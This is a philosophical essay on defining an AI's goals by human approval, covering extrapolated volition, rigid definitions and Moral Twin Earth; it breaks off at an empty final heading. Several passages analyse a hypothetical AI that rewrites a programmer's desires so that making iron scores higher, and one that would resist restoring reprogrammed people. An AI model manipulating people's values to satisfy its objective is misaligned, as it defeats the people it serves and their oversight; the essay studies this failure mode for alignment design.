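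In the comments, Ord asked where this question comes from. He called it Q_P for a person P, and asked whether it was just what P would want after hearing all the best factual and moral arguments. He also asked whether, if P's preferences later changed, P would have meant something different by "should" before the change or been wrong at one of the two times. Yudkowsky answered that Q_P is a starting state that includes a specification of how it changes in response to arguments, and he called the result of extrapolating it EV_Q_P. On his account, P makes moral progress by changing in a way that Q_P or EV_Q_P provides for, but if a hostile AI reprograms P's brain, P has been harmed and something other than "should" now directs P's actions.

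Ord tested this on an imaginary woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and after that no other argument would change her values. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is the question of what maximises Mary's pleasure or of what maximises the total. Yudkowsky said that it includes both her present concern with her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments. Her extrapolated volition may well be to maximise the total, and he thought that "should" would refer to this in her case. Ord's summary gives the same result, so the two views agree about Mary as Ord first described her.

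It is sometimes unclear which influences on Mary should count. Ord asked whether it would matter if she were strongly opposed to changing her values. Yudkowsky replied that a drug is not an argument, so people can reject the change it would make in them. But some fundamentalists might object to any change, including changes caused by evidence. Yudkowsky would say that responding to factual arguments is always valid, and he admitted that this was his own moral judgement.

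Ord had hoped to avoid such judgements. He used "best" arguments to mean only the most convincing ones, which is no more a moral claim than calling a scientific theory the best available. That reading is neutral, but it would seem to count brilliant manipulation among the best arguments. Yudkowsky thought that even the word "relevant", in "all relevant arguments", assumes a distinction between influences we approve of and influences we don't. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust even an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs but would not trust others to tell him the truth.

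The definition can't be used to choose its own conditions. If EV_Q_P were defined as whatever EV_Q_P specified, Yudkowsky wrote, the calculation would either never finish or accept any output, like the calculator that computes its own display. Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, finds a similar problem in theories that derive reasons for action from what people would favour in certain circumstances, C. Something has to make C better than other circumstances. If it is that people would favour C when in circumstances C\*, then the choice of C\* needs explaining too, and so on without end. Making C\* the same as C doesn't help, because the special status of C would still need explaining. Someone who doubts that full information makes people good judges won't be reassured to hear that fully informed people think it does. Lillehammer concludes that some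 circumstances would have to be privileged whatever anyone's response to them, which means giving up on explaining reasons by responses alone.

Yudkowsky avoids the regress by starting from the values one already has. Whoever specifies the extrapolation uses their current values to guess which changes are improvements, and other people can challenge the guess on moral grounds. But two designers with different values could specify different extrapolations of the same person, and their AIs would then pursue different targets.

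### The order of the arguments

Even if everyone agreed on which arguments to include, the result might depend on the order in which a person heard them. Yudkowsky worried that different orders could send someone into "distinct attractors", settled positions from which further arguments would not move her. Suppose the guest first hears how farm animals suffer. She gives up meat, and a later argument about the importance of her family's recipes doesn't change her mind. If she had heard about the recipes first, she might have become attached to them and found reasons to discount the suffering. She would be "fully informed" in both cases, having heard the same arguments, but could reach opposite conclusions about eating meat.

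Ord also asked whether two good changes in a person's values can add up to a bad one. Suppose P now approves of the values P will hold later, and will then approve of a third set, but P does not now approve of that third set. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilisation. That answer seems too quick, because Ord's description also fits someone who becomes cruel in small steps, approving of each one at the time.

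Yudkowsky thought that the order of valid arguments was not much of a worry when people talk to one another. It matters for a superintelligence, which could search through an enormous number of sequences. Just ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800 different orders. His main idea was that the AI should consider all the sequences together and look at where their end points agree. If the guest eats meat at some end points and not at others, but condemns pointless cruelty at all of them, only the cruelty gets a clear verdict. Vallentyne's middle category then reappears within a single person. Another commenter asked which influences would be included, and whether being hit with an iron rod would count as an argument.

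### How far better conditions help

Idealisation works best for an approver who lacks information, because it replaces her mistaken picture of the outcome with an accurate one. A guest who knew what was in the hot soup would not have ordered it. But some things people want depend on their not knowing everything. Nobody can throw a surprise party for a fully informed person, so she may not want one. One way around this is to ask what her informed self would want for her as she actually is. Arbital lists "ideal advisor" theories, some of which take this approach, among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition.

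More information doesn't free people from the demon's threat, since a fully informed person knows exactly what he will do to her. The designers would have to specify conditions without threats. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that the demon could offer a reward instead, so the conditions would also have to exclude rewards, and eventually every effect of having the attitude. Even that wouldn't cover every case. On some theories of value, cherishing a landscape is good in itself although the landscape has no value of its own, so people have a reason to cherish it that doesn't depend on any effects. Engineers would welcome approval free of threats and bribes, so this exception probably matters more to the theory of value than to them.

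Idealisation fits badly with Lewis's repair for attitudes that vanish when tested. His repair keeps the basis of the person's present attitude fixed while she answers, whereas idealisation deliberately changes that basis by giving her new facts and arguments. A designer could specify that the question has no effect on the ideal approver, but learning everything would change her far more than a question would. If she no longer likes the soup at the end, the designer has to decide whether the process corrected her liking or destroyed it.

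Better conditions can remove disagreements that rest on ignorance. Whether they would remove others depends on how much reason requires of everyone. Michael Smith, in a paper first published alongside Lewis's in 1989, argues that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by principles that bind every rational creature. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is at least somewhat desirable. Smith contrasts moral concern with love of one's city. A citizen of Leningrad has no grounds for thinking a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin, but we do think someone who cares nothing for justice is mistaken. Smith accepts that there may be no such universal principles, in which case every claim that an act is right would be strictly false unless we settled for a less ambitious idea of rightness. Donald Davidson argues that enlightened people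 who fully understood one another would come to share values. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, finds that this argument supports agreement only on a limited range of fairly basic values. An AI might then learn that everyone would want it to relieve pain without learning what everyone would want it to do about affirmative action.

All of this help comes from attitudes people may never have. A host can observe the guest's approval tonight, but the guest's approval after learning every fact and hearing the arguments in every order is only a possibility, and which possibility counts depends on how the designers define E. The formula also still contains h, so unless the designers specify whose state the extrapolation starts from, and when, an AI could change the guest first and extrapolate from the result.

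## What the word "actual" fixes and what it leaves open

Possible approval is hard to pin down, so designers might count only actual approval. This "actual restriction" can mean several things. It can count only responses that occur, and not those people would give if asked. It can require that the approvers exist. Or it can judge every possible world, including those where people feel differently, by the attitudes people have in our world. A designer could adopt any one of these without the others, and they deal with different counterexamples.

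### Responses that occur

A host who counts only the approval his guest actually feels doesn't have to work out what she would think after hearing every argument in every order. If she enjoyed the soup, her enjoyment counts, even if it would have vanished had he asked about it. But he may have trouble finding out that she enjoyed it.

He can still plan if only her attitude has to be actual, and not the dinner, because she can have an attitude tonight toward a dinner that never takes place. But she has never thought about most of the soups he could make. Similarly, an AI comparing a million plans would find that people had no attitude toward nearly all of them. If it treated those plans as not approved, it could do only what people had already thought of.

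Philosophers usually avoid this by defining properties in terms of dispositions, which people can have without showing them. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) gives the example of being funny. He says that *The Simpsons* is funny even though on some days it doesn't amuse even the people who like it, and that some other things seem funny but aren't. A definition based on what people are disposed to find amusing allows for both. If being funny required actual amusement, an episode would stop being funny whenever it amused nobody.

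Counting only actual responses also lets in most of the bad cases. The guest who ordered hot soup from a misleading menu actually approved of her order, and a frightened person who comes to admire the demon actually admires him. The programmer's love of iron is hypothetical at first, but it becomes actual once the AI operates on him.

### People who exist

Requiring the approvers to exist rules out imaginary ones, such as the perfect square-detectors. It would also rule out the "ideal observer" of a well-known moral theory, a fully rational and perfectly benevolent being who would disapprove of all and only wrong actions, because nobody is like that. Vallentyne, who suggested the requirement, sets this consequence aside in a note. A designer could get much of the theory back by asking how existing people would respond if they were more rational and more benevolent. This would meet the requirement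 because the people exist, even though their responses are hypothetical.

Under this requirement, an AI couldn't justify filling the galaxy with iron on the grounds that some possible people would love it. But it could create those people, who would then exist. Hibbard's agent avoids this by counting only people who exist when it starts, but that rule adds a cutoff date that isn't part of the meaning of "exist". The altered programmer is a harder case for the requirement, because he existed all along.

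Fixing a date also leaves out the approval of people born after it. An AI planning a dam to last two hundred years would consult almost none of the people who will ever live below it. Future residents would matter only as far as people alive at the start cared about them.

### Our attitudes as the standard for every world

Neither requirement helps with Vallentyne's world in which changes in the atmosphere have led people to approve of torture for fun, because those people exist in that world and their approval occurs there. To avoid concluding that torture for fun is permissible in that world, we have to judge it by attitudes from outside that world.

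Let w be a possible world, h_w the mental state of the people in it, and o_w the outcome there. A non-rigid definition gives the world the score

$$A(h_w, o_w)$$

This is the score A(h_a, o_a) that tempted the AI to change people, written for worlds instead of actions. If @ stands for the actual world, the rigid definition that uses our own attitudes gives

$$A(h_@, o_w)$$

Now only the outcome varies from world to world. A world with 20 units of what the programmer originally wanted scores 20 and a world with 30 units of iron scores 0, whatever the programmer in that world wants. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what he wants, provided that h_@ is his state before the AI acts. The word "actual" doesn't guarantee this by itself.

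A theory can be rigid without using actual attitudes. The ideal observer theory, for example, is rigid, but the attitudes it refers to don't belong to any actual person. The restriction to actual approval is closer to what Vallentyne calls a speaker-indexed account, on which the truth of a speaker's claims about right and wrong depends on the attitudes of her own society at the time she speaks.

Non-rigid definitions have some defences. One could partly idealise the attitudes in each world, for instance by asking what its people would approve of if they were better informed and kinder. Torture would then be permissible in fewer worlds, and the definition would stay non-rigid as long as some variation between people remained. Vallentyne also thinks we sometimes want to assess an action from the agent's own point of view. If someone grew up where everybody approved of torture, we may judge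 her less harshly than we judge what she did. A non-rigid definition could suit our judgement of her, but it still seems wrong about the torture.

A non-rigid definition also seems right for some words. Rigid and non-rigid definitions agree about the actual world, where h_w and h_@ are the same, so we can choose between them only by asking what we would say if attitudes had been different. López de Sa imagines that everyone's sense of humour changed so thoroughly that *The Simpsons* amused nobody. Following Gerald Lang, he thinks we wouldn't take seriously the claim that it was still funny. So "funny" fits a non-rigid definition, which he calls flexible, and he says the same about "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable". He would extend this to moral words, but admits that his case relies on intuitions that many people say they don't share. Torture for fun seems to be one case where they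 wouldn't share them.

A host can use both kinds of definition, because his guest's present attitudes can be the fixed standard and still favour giving people what tastes good to them at the time. Her rating of 2 for hot soup applies to hot soup served to her tonight. If a year of chilli changes her tastes, the outcome next year will include a woman who enjoys chilli, and tonight's guest would probably approve of that woman getting a dinner she likes. A rigid definition therefore need not require the host to serve her mild soup for ever, provided that o describes the people in the outcome as well as the soup.

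### Vallentyne's argument that rigid definitions are objectivist

In the philosophy of language, a rigid designator refers to the same object in every possible world where that object exists and never refers to anything else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rigid Designators*. "George Washington" is rigid because it refers to the same man even when we talk about a world in which he stayed a farmer, while "the first president of the United States" is not, because it would refer to someone else in that world.

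Vallentyne explains rigid definitions by comparing them with a definition of water. We identify water as the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers. That stuff is H₂O, and on the definition he considers, "water" refers to whatever has that chemical structure, in any world. A different clear liquid wouldn't be what we now call water, even if it filled the rivers of another world and people there drank it, or if it filled our own rivers next century. Rivers and drinking help us identify water, but something can be water without having anything to do with them.

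Vallentyne argues that in a rigid definition of wrongness, disapproval identifies what wrongness is without being part of it, just as we can identify water as the stuff we drink and find in rivers. Suppose that people in our world, under the specified conditions, disapprove of exactly those actions that inflict pain for fun or break a promise. By the rigid definition, an action in any world is wrong if and only if our people, responding as they do here, would disapprove of it. Since their responses are fixed, the wrong actions in every possible world are those that inflict pain for fun or break a promise. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness *is* this feature. Nobody's approval is part of it, and an action could have it in a world where nobody disapproved of anything. He calls this a form of objectivism.

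Vallentyne states three assumptions on which the argument rests. The first is that people's responses depend on features of the action, so that under the specified conditions some feature is enough, given the laws of nature, to produce disapproval. The second is that if several features are each enough, having at least one of them counts as a single attribute. The third is that two attributes that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same attribute.

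The assumption about responses matters most to a designer. If the guest's rating depended on her mood, no feature of a soup would guarantee a 7, and holding her attitudes fixed wouldn't determine which soups to cook.

Vallentyne says he is using "attribute" so broadly that any list of features counts as one. His example is having a mass of exactly 2 kilograms or a velocity of exactly 20 kilometres per hour, which many philosophers would deny is a natural property. This broad definition is enough for his argument, but it may not help an engineer. If the things people approve of have nothing in common except that people approve of them, an AI could have great difficulty learning from examples which new cases belong on the list.

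The last assumption is the easiest to resist, as the example of colour shows. Some philosophers think that redness is a disposition to look red to people with the eyes we actually have. López de Sa points out that they can accept the same rigid definition as philosophers who think redness is a fully objective property of surfaces. Both can say that a tomato would still be red if our eyes changed, but they disagree about whether looking red to us is part of the nature of redness. Vallentyne's way of counting attributes removes this disagreement, because it treats the disposition and the surface property as one attribute if they belong to the same things in every world. Someone who distinguishes attributes more finely could accept the rest of his argument and still insist that wrongness involves our responses. Vallentyne claims only that the two attributes are identical "in at least one important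 sense".

This makes little difference to what an AI should do, because on either view the same actions are wrong in the same worlds. It matters more to philosophers who wanted right and wrong to come from us. A rigid definition still avoids mysterious moral properties, since there is nothing mysterious about the property of inflicting pain for fun, but it loses much of the connection between morality and people's concerns.

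A designer who worries about manipulation wants the AI to have a target that it cannot change by changing people's attitudes. In the story of the sealed envelope, nothing anyone says changes what is written on the paper. Under a rigid definition, our approval determines which paper is in the envelope, and the AI then has to find out what the paper describes.

### What we desire and what morality is about

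The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a similar reading of Yudkowsky's views when the two discussed them online. Yudkowsky had written that he didn't recognise his position in descriptions of rigid designation. Someone who thinks of Euclidean geometry whenever he hears the sound "numbers" has attached the sound to something else, rather than made a false statement about numbers. Another participant replied that this was a separate matter, because rigid designation concerns what one speaker's word refers to when she talks about other worlds, and doesn't imply that everybody who makes the same sound means the same thing. If "right" is rigid in my language, then murder is wrong even in a world where I want to commit it, although the murderous version of me may still use the sound "right" for murder.

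Chappell distinguished what a concept refers to from how it came to refer to it. On his reading of Yudkowsky, our moral concepts refer to love, friendship and so on because those are the things we desire, or would desire under better conditions. Most of our desires are not about our own desires, so morality isn't about our desires either. A mother who wants her son to be healthy wants his health, not the fulfilment of her own wish. An AI that took its goal from what she wants would look after the boy, but one whose goal was to fulfil her wishes could also succeed by making her stop caring about him.

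Yudkowsky thought this sounded good but wanted to be able to say it without the word "reference", since how a thought refers to something also needs explaining. He found it odd to ask how our moral concepts came to pick out certain properties, and compared it to asking how counting upwards came to pick out the natural numbers. He would rather ask how those concepts came to move us. His reservation doesn't seem to affect the difference between the two AIs.

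Some desires, however, *are* about desires. Suppose people in our world approved unconditionally of everyone getting whatever they want. A rigid definition would fix that attitude, and an AI could satisfy it by making everyone want iron and then supplying iron. Real people's attitudes are probably more discriminating. The programmer who gave the instruction rated a world full of iron at 0, and most people who like seeing others get their way would object to brain surgery as a means to it. But a rigid definition protects people from such surgery only if they already disapprove of being changed in this way.

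### If our own attitudes are the bad ones

Our world could have had the atmosphere that made people approve of torture. People in that world could also define wrongness by "actual" attitudes, and by their definition we would be depraved. Vallentyne says that a rigid definition avoids the problem if one chooses the right people, time and world, but a designer needs a way to tell which ones are right.

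If whether something is wrong depends on what the speaker's society would approve of after considering it, then an abolitionist whose society would have approved of slavery said something false when she called it wrong. Her statement could have become true only once enough members of that society had changed their minds.

A defender of the definition can reply that it concerns how people are disposed to respond under its conditions, and that their everyday verdicts may depend on self-interest or on having avoided the subject. Väyrynen explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that the philosopher Richard Boyd takes this view of past disputes over slavery and the divine right of kings. Because people's moral beliefs later converged, Boyd thinks it plausible that bias had distorted some of the earlier ones. Better conditions might therefore show that the abolitionist was right about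 her neighbours' deeper dispositions, but they might also show that she was wrong, in which case this defence fails.

Stronger idealisation would more reliably imply that slavery is wrong. But Vallentyne, crediting the point to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, warns that the more the ideal approvers differ from the people who make moral judgements, the less clear it is why their responses should matter to those people, who are neither perfectly rational nor fully benevolent.

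A non-rigid definition would do no better in our own world, because it uses the same attitudes there. If we are depraved, both definitions are wrong about us. But only the rigid one also uses our attitudes to judge people in other worlds, who may be better than we are. Suppose that people in another world have come to care about animals whose suffering we ignore. They would condemn farms that we permit, but a rigid definition would still count those farms as acceptable. How far this problem extends depends on whether we already approve of deferring to people who have thought harder about animals. If we do, A(h_@, o) can be high for a world that we would not have thought of building. If we don't, the rigid definition applies our mistaken attitudes to that world too.

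### Lewis's discomfort

Lewis was uneasy that his theory came so close to making values vary with our dispositions. Philosophers dispute whether his definition is rigid. Vallentyne lists it among the rigid accounts, while López de Sa defends a flexible account that he says he takes mainly from Lewis. Lewis called his metaethical position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains this as the view that what a person correctly claims to be good depends on that person's attitudes.

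Adding "actual" to the definition stops us from saying that different things would have been good if our dispositions had been different, but it might leave the discomfort in place. Suppose we say that something is good if and only if we, as we actually are, are disposed to value it. Then we can truly say that torture would still have been bad if we had been disposed to value it. But if we had been so disposed, we would have used the same definition in the same way, and "as we actually are" would have referred to our cruel dispositions, just as "here" refers to Oslo when someone says it in Oslo and to Lima when someone says it in Lima. We could then have said "torture is good" and been right by the definition.

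The reply is that this is only a fact about words. If people in another world called cruelty "good", cruelty wouldn't be good there, any more than a liquid becomes water because somebody calls it "water". That seems correct, and it also answers the worry that our morality would permit torture in a world where people liked it. But it doesn't remove the impression that we were lucky, because we and the cruel people followed the same rule, and nothing in the rule gave either of us reason to suspect that we had started from the wrong attitudes.

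Because "actual" works like "here", two AIs with the same instruction to serve people's actual attitudes would have different targets if one of them ran in the cruel world. Vallentyne points out that his definition of water has this feature too, because it fixes what "water" refers to anew each time the word is used. Saul Kripke's account of names instead ties later uses of a word to an original act of naming. To apply this to morality, someone would have to choose an original context and tie later uses of "wrong" to the attitudes people had then. People whose attitudes had since changed would still mean the same thing by the word and could disagree with their ancestors.

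Lewis defined values as what we are disposed to value, and he meant this definition to be analytic, or true in virtue of what "value" means. He thought that people investigating values ignore any supposed possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why, since it implies that "no such possibility exists". Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes this defence and disputes it. Someone may care a great deal about having very clean and tidy surroundings while doubting that tidiness has much value. Such a person seems to take seriously the possibility that Lewis says people ignore.

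Lewis anticipated this kind of objection. He asked for a detailed story about something specific that is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse, and said he had no idea how to tell one. Svavarsdóttir thinks a theological story could supply the detail. A believer might say that God has given us a purpose we would never come to care about, even if we saw it clearly. Someone can understand this story while thinking it false, and that is enough to challenge a claim about what the word means.

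She concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended the theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept, but that one could defend it as a proposal to reform the concept. An AI designer can readily accept this, since a specification doesn't have to report what "good" already means. But the designer then can't dismiss the doubts of the believer, or of the woman who questions whether tidiness matters, as confusion about what "good" means, because both can ask why they should adopt the reform.

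Svavarsdóttir also raises a "so what?" objection, asking why learning what one is disposed to value should settle whether one's commitments deserve criticism. People who ask about value may just want the correct answer, in which case they would be glad to get it from an oracle. Or they may want to go through the thinking and feeling themselves, in which case an oracle would spoil the process, like someone who names the killer when you are on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that defenders of the theory should say the latter. On that view, an AI that worked out people's dispositions and acted on them would be like the oracle, because it would skip the thinking and feeling they wanted to do themselves.

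### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth argument in the early 1990s against naturalist theories of morality, on which moral facts are a kind of natural fact. Chappell's summary, *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), begins with the point that all such theories need some account of how words like "right" come to refer to natural properties. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever property causes us to praise actions. If that property is maximising happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness. But in another society with very similar moral practices, a different property could cause people to praise actions.

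The argument follows Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the lakes and taps of another planet contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Most people agree that when the planet's inhabitants say "water", they are talking about XYZ, and that we are talking about H₂O. In Väyrynen's version of the moral case, people on Earth call an option "good" when it maximises overall happiness, while their twins call it "good" when they can will it as a universal law. Both societies use the word to guide their choices and to decide whom to resent. Suppose somebody could kill one innocent person to save many. We say this would be good, and our twins say it wouldn't. If "good" worked like "water", it would refer to a different property on each planet and both statements could be true, yet we and our twins seem to be disagreeing.

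The argument was first aimed at Boyd's theory, but Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, applied it to response-dependent theories. On a rigid definition indexed to the speaker, when we call torture for fun wrong, we mean that it has the feature that draws disapproval from people as *we* actually are. When people from the cruel world deny that it is wrong, they mean that it lacks the feature that draws disapproval from *them*. The two claims are compatible, like "it's raining here" and "it isn't raining here" said by two people on the telephone.

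Väyrynen defends Boyd by considering whether the two societies' uses of "good" converge as they keep reasoning. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to goodness only if its users have some ability to learn about goodness and improve their beliefs. If the two uses converge, the societies were probably talking about the same thing all along, and a real disagreement explains their earlier arguments. If they don't, even without bias, at least one society must have started from beliefs too far from the truth, used unreliable methods, or used the word for some other purpose. Väyrynen thinks that in each case it is no longer clear that both societies mean the same thing by "good", so the intuition behind the argument loses its force.

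He leaves open whether this helps theories other than Boyd's, and it seems to help a definition by approval only partly. If people would approve of the same things under better conditions, a definition that uses those conditions gives their words a common reference. But Boyd's condition assumes that what is good doesn't depend on how people respond, so that they can be right or wrong about it. When we and the cruel people respond differently under the same good conditions, a definition by approval leaves no further fact that either side has missed.

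*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who accept that the two societies do not disagree, whatever our intuitions suggest. Horgan and Timmons stand by the intuitions. They answer Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, and had earlier argued in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that David Copp's defence of naturalism only showed how deep naturalism's difficulties were.

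Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that Holland's version works only against theories that define moral value directly by people's responses. One could instead give a response-dependent account of more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, and build a moral theory from those. Similarly, the host let his guest's later tastes decide what was delicious but judged the whole dinner by a fixed standard. People can differ about what benefits them without seeming to contradict each other about right and wrong. But the difficulty would return if two societies built different theories from the same notions, and Gert would then need another way to decide which theory was correct.

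The most useful reply here seems to be one of three that Merli offers in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002). He suggests combining naturalism about moral judgements with the view that the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude rather than describing anything. Two societies could then use "good" for different properties and still conflict, because one is for the killing and the other is against it. This doesn't show that their statements about goodness contradict each other, so Horgan and Timmons may not be satisfied. But it does fit two societies that share one AI. Even if both spoke truly about what they called "good", the AI could not both kill the innocent person and spare him, and its designers would have to decide whose actual attitudes it served.

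## When the AI's own choice decides which attitudes are actual

Even when an AI serves only one person, telling it to go by his actual attitudes may not settle what it should do, because its actions can determine what those attitudes are.

### Two plans and two standards

The AI in *Morality as Fixed Computation* is in effect choosing between two plans. It can leave the programmer alone and make 20 units of X, or it can change him and make 30 units of iron. We can judge both plans by the attitudes he has before the operation, or judge both by the attitudes he would have after it:

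| Standard | Leave him alone and make X | Change him and make iron |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes before the operation | 20 | 0 |
| His attitudes after the operation | 0 | 60 |

The numbers are Yudkowsky's, but the arrangement and the argument that follows are not. His rows gave the state the programmer ends up in, while each row here gives the attitudes we judge a plan by. This lets us ask what the unaltered programmer thinks of a plan that would alter him.

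If the AI leaves the programmer alone, his actual attitudes are the ones in the top row, which favor leaving him alone by 20 to 0. If it changes him, his actual attitudes are the ones in the bottom row, which favor changing him by 60 to 0. Each plan is therefore best by the attitudes it makes actual. The restriction to actual approval prevents the AI from relying on attitudes that nobody ends up having, but an AI that changes the programmer doesn't need to rely on them.

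In general, plan a passes this test if, for every alternative b,

$$A(h_a, o_a) \ge A(h_a, o_b)$$

Both plans pass. If the designers tell the AI to choose whichever passing plan scores highest, it compares 20 with 60 and makes iron, which is what it would have done without the restriction. Without that instruction, it could choose either plan.

The dated restriction uses the top row for both plans. It scores each plan as A(h₀, o_a), where h₀ is the programmer's state before the AI first acts, so it selects X. The date has to come before the AI acts because a later date would again use whichever row the AI had brought about. If the programmer hates the idea of the operation, the 0 in the top row should be a negative number, which strengthens the case for X.

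### Verdicts that depend on what one does

The actual restriction violates normative invariance, a principle in moral philosophy that Krister Bykvist has examined. It requires that whether an act is right should not depend on whether one performs it. Under the actual restriction, changing the programmer is right if the AI does it and wrong if it doesn't. The restriction is therefore no use as advice, because the AI would need to know what it was going to do before it could work out what it ought to do. It is also no use as a basis for criticism, since anyone who changed people thoroughly enough would turn out to have been right.

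Caspar Hare discusses a related difficulty for the view that only the interests of actual people matter. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live in constant pain. If they have her, her suffering counts and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, she never exists, so no actual person's interests count against having her. The couple can avoid doing wrong by not having her. The AI's position is more awkward because both of its plans pass the test of actual approval.

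In other cases, neither plan passes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. If the assistant does nothing, Derek stays ambitious, and by his actual attitudes it should have encouraged him. If it encourages him, he becomes an unhappy poet, and by his actual attitudes it should have left him alone. The dated restriction at least gives an answer here, which is to make Derek a poet, though that isn't obviously right.

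### Creating attitudes in order to satisfy them

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would replace all of a person's desires. Before taking it, he loves his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Afterwards he would want only things like mindless work and television, and would have a more satisfying life overall. He would be glad of either choice, because he would value his marriage if he refused the pill and television if he took it. His choice has the same structure as the AI's, except that it determines his own desires.

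If the best life is simply the one with the most satisfaction, he should take the pill. John Rawls objected that such a view turns us into "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. Some philosophers therefore hold that it is good to satisfy the attitudes people have, but not good in itself to create new attitudes and satisfy those. A host does his guest no favour by making her thirsty so that he can bring her water. On this view, supplying iron to the altered programmer does not count as a benefit, because he wants iron only because of the AI's plan, while his frustrated desire for X still counts as a loss.

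Such a view can count only the attitudes people have now, which amounts to the dated restriction, or it can count all the attitudes they will have whatever anyone chooses. Suppose the guest is about to spend a year abroad in a place where everybody eats chilli, and she will come home loving it whatever the host does. He is filling her freezer with soup for her return. He should cook mild soup if he counts only her present attitudes, but hot soup if he counts the ones she is going to have anyway. Hot soup seems the better answer, and the second option gives him no motive to change her, because it excludes any taste that depends on his choice. But a powerful AI affects almost everything about how people develop, so very few of their future attitudes would be independent of its choices.

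Another option is to give some weight to both the programmer's old desire and the new one, since the old one was also actual until the operation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a proposal of this kind by Richard Pettigrew, who thinks rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves.

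In the programmer's case, this weighting lowers the score for manipulation but doesn't rule it out. Suppose his earlier self has weight p and his later self has weight 1 − p. If the AI leaves him alone, both selves want X and the plan scores 20. If it changes him, only the later self is pleased, and the plan scores 60(1 − p). The AI will therefore change him unless the earlier self's weight is at least 2/3. If it could make 300 units of iron instead of 30, that weight would have to be at least 29/30. As the AI becomes more capable, the weighting has to move closer to the dated restriction to prevent manipulation.

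### Choosing the date

The commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* who proposed the dated restriction called it an easy fix and thought it disproved Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could patch the design. The restriction does seem to remove the motive in Yudkowsky's example, but the designers then have to choose a date and accept the consequences of that choice.

A person's attitudes on any one day may not be very representative. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises applications of AI alignment for relying on users' preferences at a single point in time, and points out that researchers need data collected over time to see whether and how preferences change. Some of the variation is systematic. Kanwal and Tran describe how people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it becomes available. If the AI relies on the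 attitudes people have when planning, it will always hold them to the plan. That may suit someone who has asked for help with a diet, but it would leave her unable to change her mind about dieting.

People also live with more than one AI. If every new system takes its standard from people's attitudes at the time it starts, that standard includes whatever changes the previous system made to those attitudes. Keeping an old standard avoids this, but it becomes more out of date every year.

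A second commenter proposed that the AI should do what its creator would want at the time of creating it, and expected this to include following his later wishes, provided that nobody had tampered with them. This still relies on the creator's wishes at that earlier time, but lets him decide how much authority his later self should have. Whether it works depends on his views about tampering at that time. If he gives his later self unlimited authority, he approves in advance of whatever his altered self approves of, and the AI can make iron again.

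### People who have come to like murder

Another commenter, Tom McCabe, asked what the AI should do if someone reprogrammed everybody to like murder, whether as murderer or victim. It could follow people's earlier preferences, either by reprogramming them to hate murder again or by forcibly preventing the murders, which would cause great distress. Or it could follow their current preferences and create lots of new people so that there could be more murders. McCabe asked whether the AI should work out its standard once, when it starts, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes.

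Most people would probably want the AI to use the earlier preferences. But the dated restriction ensures this only if the AI was already running when people were reprogrammed. If the designers switched it on the day after, the restriction would tie it to the reprogrammed preferences, which would commit it to murder and give it reason to resist anyone who tried to change people back.

One participant answered that he would like the AI to reprogram everyone back, freeze them indefinitely, or put them in a simulation where they only thought they were murdering each other. He wasn't going to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe warned him against getting stuck in a self-justifying loop. Someone born in 1800 who travelled to the present might refuse to listen to modern arguments against slavery on the same grounds. The participant accepted the warning in general but not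 for murder, because if he knew anything about morality, he knew that murder was wrong.

McCabe's comparison illustrates lock-in: an AI whose standard was fixed in 1800 would regard the abolition of slavery much as we regard the reprogramming, as a change in people's attitudes that it had no reason to respect. He suggested that an AI could instead discard its moral system and start again whenever it noticed a very large change in human morality. But then fixing the standard to a date would be pointless, because anyone able to cause a large enough change, including the AI, could reset it.

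Yudkowsky's distinction between moral progress and harm, which he drew in answer to Ord, separates the two cases. The time traveller would be responding to arguments, and responsiveness to arguments was part of his outlook in 1800. Nobody argued the murder-lovers into anything. A designer can combine this with a date by scoring each plan as

$$A(E(h_0), o_a)$$

where E(h₀) is the state that people would reach from their original attitudes by legitimate changes. An AI built in 1800 might then have opposed slavery even though many of the people around it did not.

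Whether it really would have depends on what the designers include in E. They would presumably include facts and valid arguments, but much of the change in people's values over the past two centuries may have had other causes. Kanwal and Tran report Ronald Inglehart's view that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, and that societies change as younger generations replace older ones. If he is right, people in 1800 might have heard every argument and still not reached the values of their descendants. The designers would have to decide whether growing up in more secure conditions is a legitimate way to acquire values, and they would decide this with the attitudes of 1800.

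### A model in which the ratings can change

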